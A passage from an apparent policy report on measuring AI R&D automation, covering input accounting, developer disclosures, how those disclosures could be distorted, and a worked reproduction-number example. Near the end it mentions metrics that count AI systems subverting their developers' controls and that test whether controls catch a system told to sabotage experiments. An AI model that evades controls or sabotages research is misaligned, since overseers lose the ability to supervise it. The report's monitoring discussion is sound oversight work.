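Sunehag recommends counting human and machine work separately, because one can fall while the other rises. If one generation takes 1,000 researcher-years and 100 million chip-hours, and the next takes 500 researcher-years and 300 million chip-hours, progress may speed up as long as human work is the bottleneck. But computation could eventually become the bottleneck for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

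Outside contributions complicate the test. Programmers and coding agents added 7.38 billion changes to projects on GitHub in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and AI developers train models on selected code from such projects. This material can speed up AI progress even if each comparable improvement takes more total work than the last. To test a single laboratory fairly, an evaluator would have to count the work outsiders did for it or give the old and new systems the same outside material.

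### What developers would have to disclose

Cunningham and colleagues name three main gaps in the data: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside developers, how research spending is split between inputs, and how much models contribute to technical advances. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that overlap with these, including capital's share of research spending and how researchers spend their time. They want companies and independent organisations to track these measures, with government support.

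Developers already publish some relevant figures. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported on the productivity of their contributors. OpenAI has also reported how fast its researchers run experiments and how often agents need human help on tasks of different lengths. But Tadepalli notes that each developer chooses its own statistics, which may not be the ones that matter most for forecasting.

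The next table matches possible disclosures with the quantities they would help to estimate, and shows how a developer could distort each one.

| Disclosure | Quantity it would help to estimate | How to distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of recent models, with efficiency at several model sizes | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, and its effect on capability | Choose favourable benchmarks, or leave out compute used to make training data |
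| Research spending by input, with a price index | Growth in research effort | Move product engineers or customer computing into or out of the research budget |
| Share of research spending on AI agents | Effect of capability on research effort | Value the chips at cost instead of at market price |
| Trials comparing older and newer models | Effect of capability on research effort | Choose tasks that suit the newer model |
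| Managers' estimates of progress with more staff or more chips | How well labour can replace compute | Exaggerate the shortage of whatever the managers want |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks still limit the research | Record time spent correcting AI's work as original research |

Accounting choices can greatly change the estimated reproduction number. Suppose that agents use computing worth $15 million at market prices, out of a research budget of $100 million. With γ at 0.3, the reproduction number is 0.29. If the developer owns the chips and records only a third of the market price, agents appear to account for $5 million out of $90 million, and the number falls to 0.11. Capital's share of spending, the measure Chan and colleagues propose, can rise because a developer runs more experiments, even if its agents do no more research than before.

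The most direct way to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of both. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this is expensive, and suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected 5 per cent more progress from doubling either alone but 60 per cent more from doubling both, labour and compute would be poor substitutes.

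Some of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose would show whether people can still supervise AI research as it speeds up, though they give little information about the strength of the feedback. These measures include counting incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' controls, and testing whether those controls would catch a system told to sabotage experiments. A developer could report fewer incidents by looking less carefully. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed values of its own metrics at which it would limit automation.

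Tadepalli's results suggest that disclosing better data on efficiency growth would help most in judging whether fully automated research would sustain its own acceleration. The larger gap in judging whether AI development has already reached the threshold is evidence of how capability affects research effort. A developer could start to fill that gap by running controlled trials each time it releases a new model.
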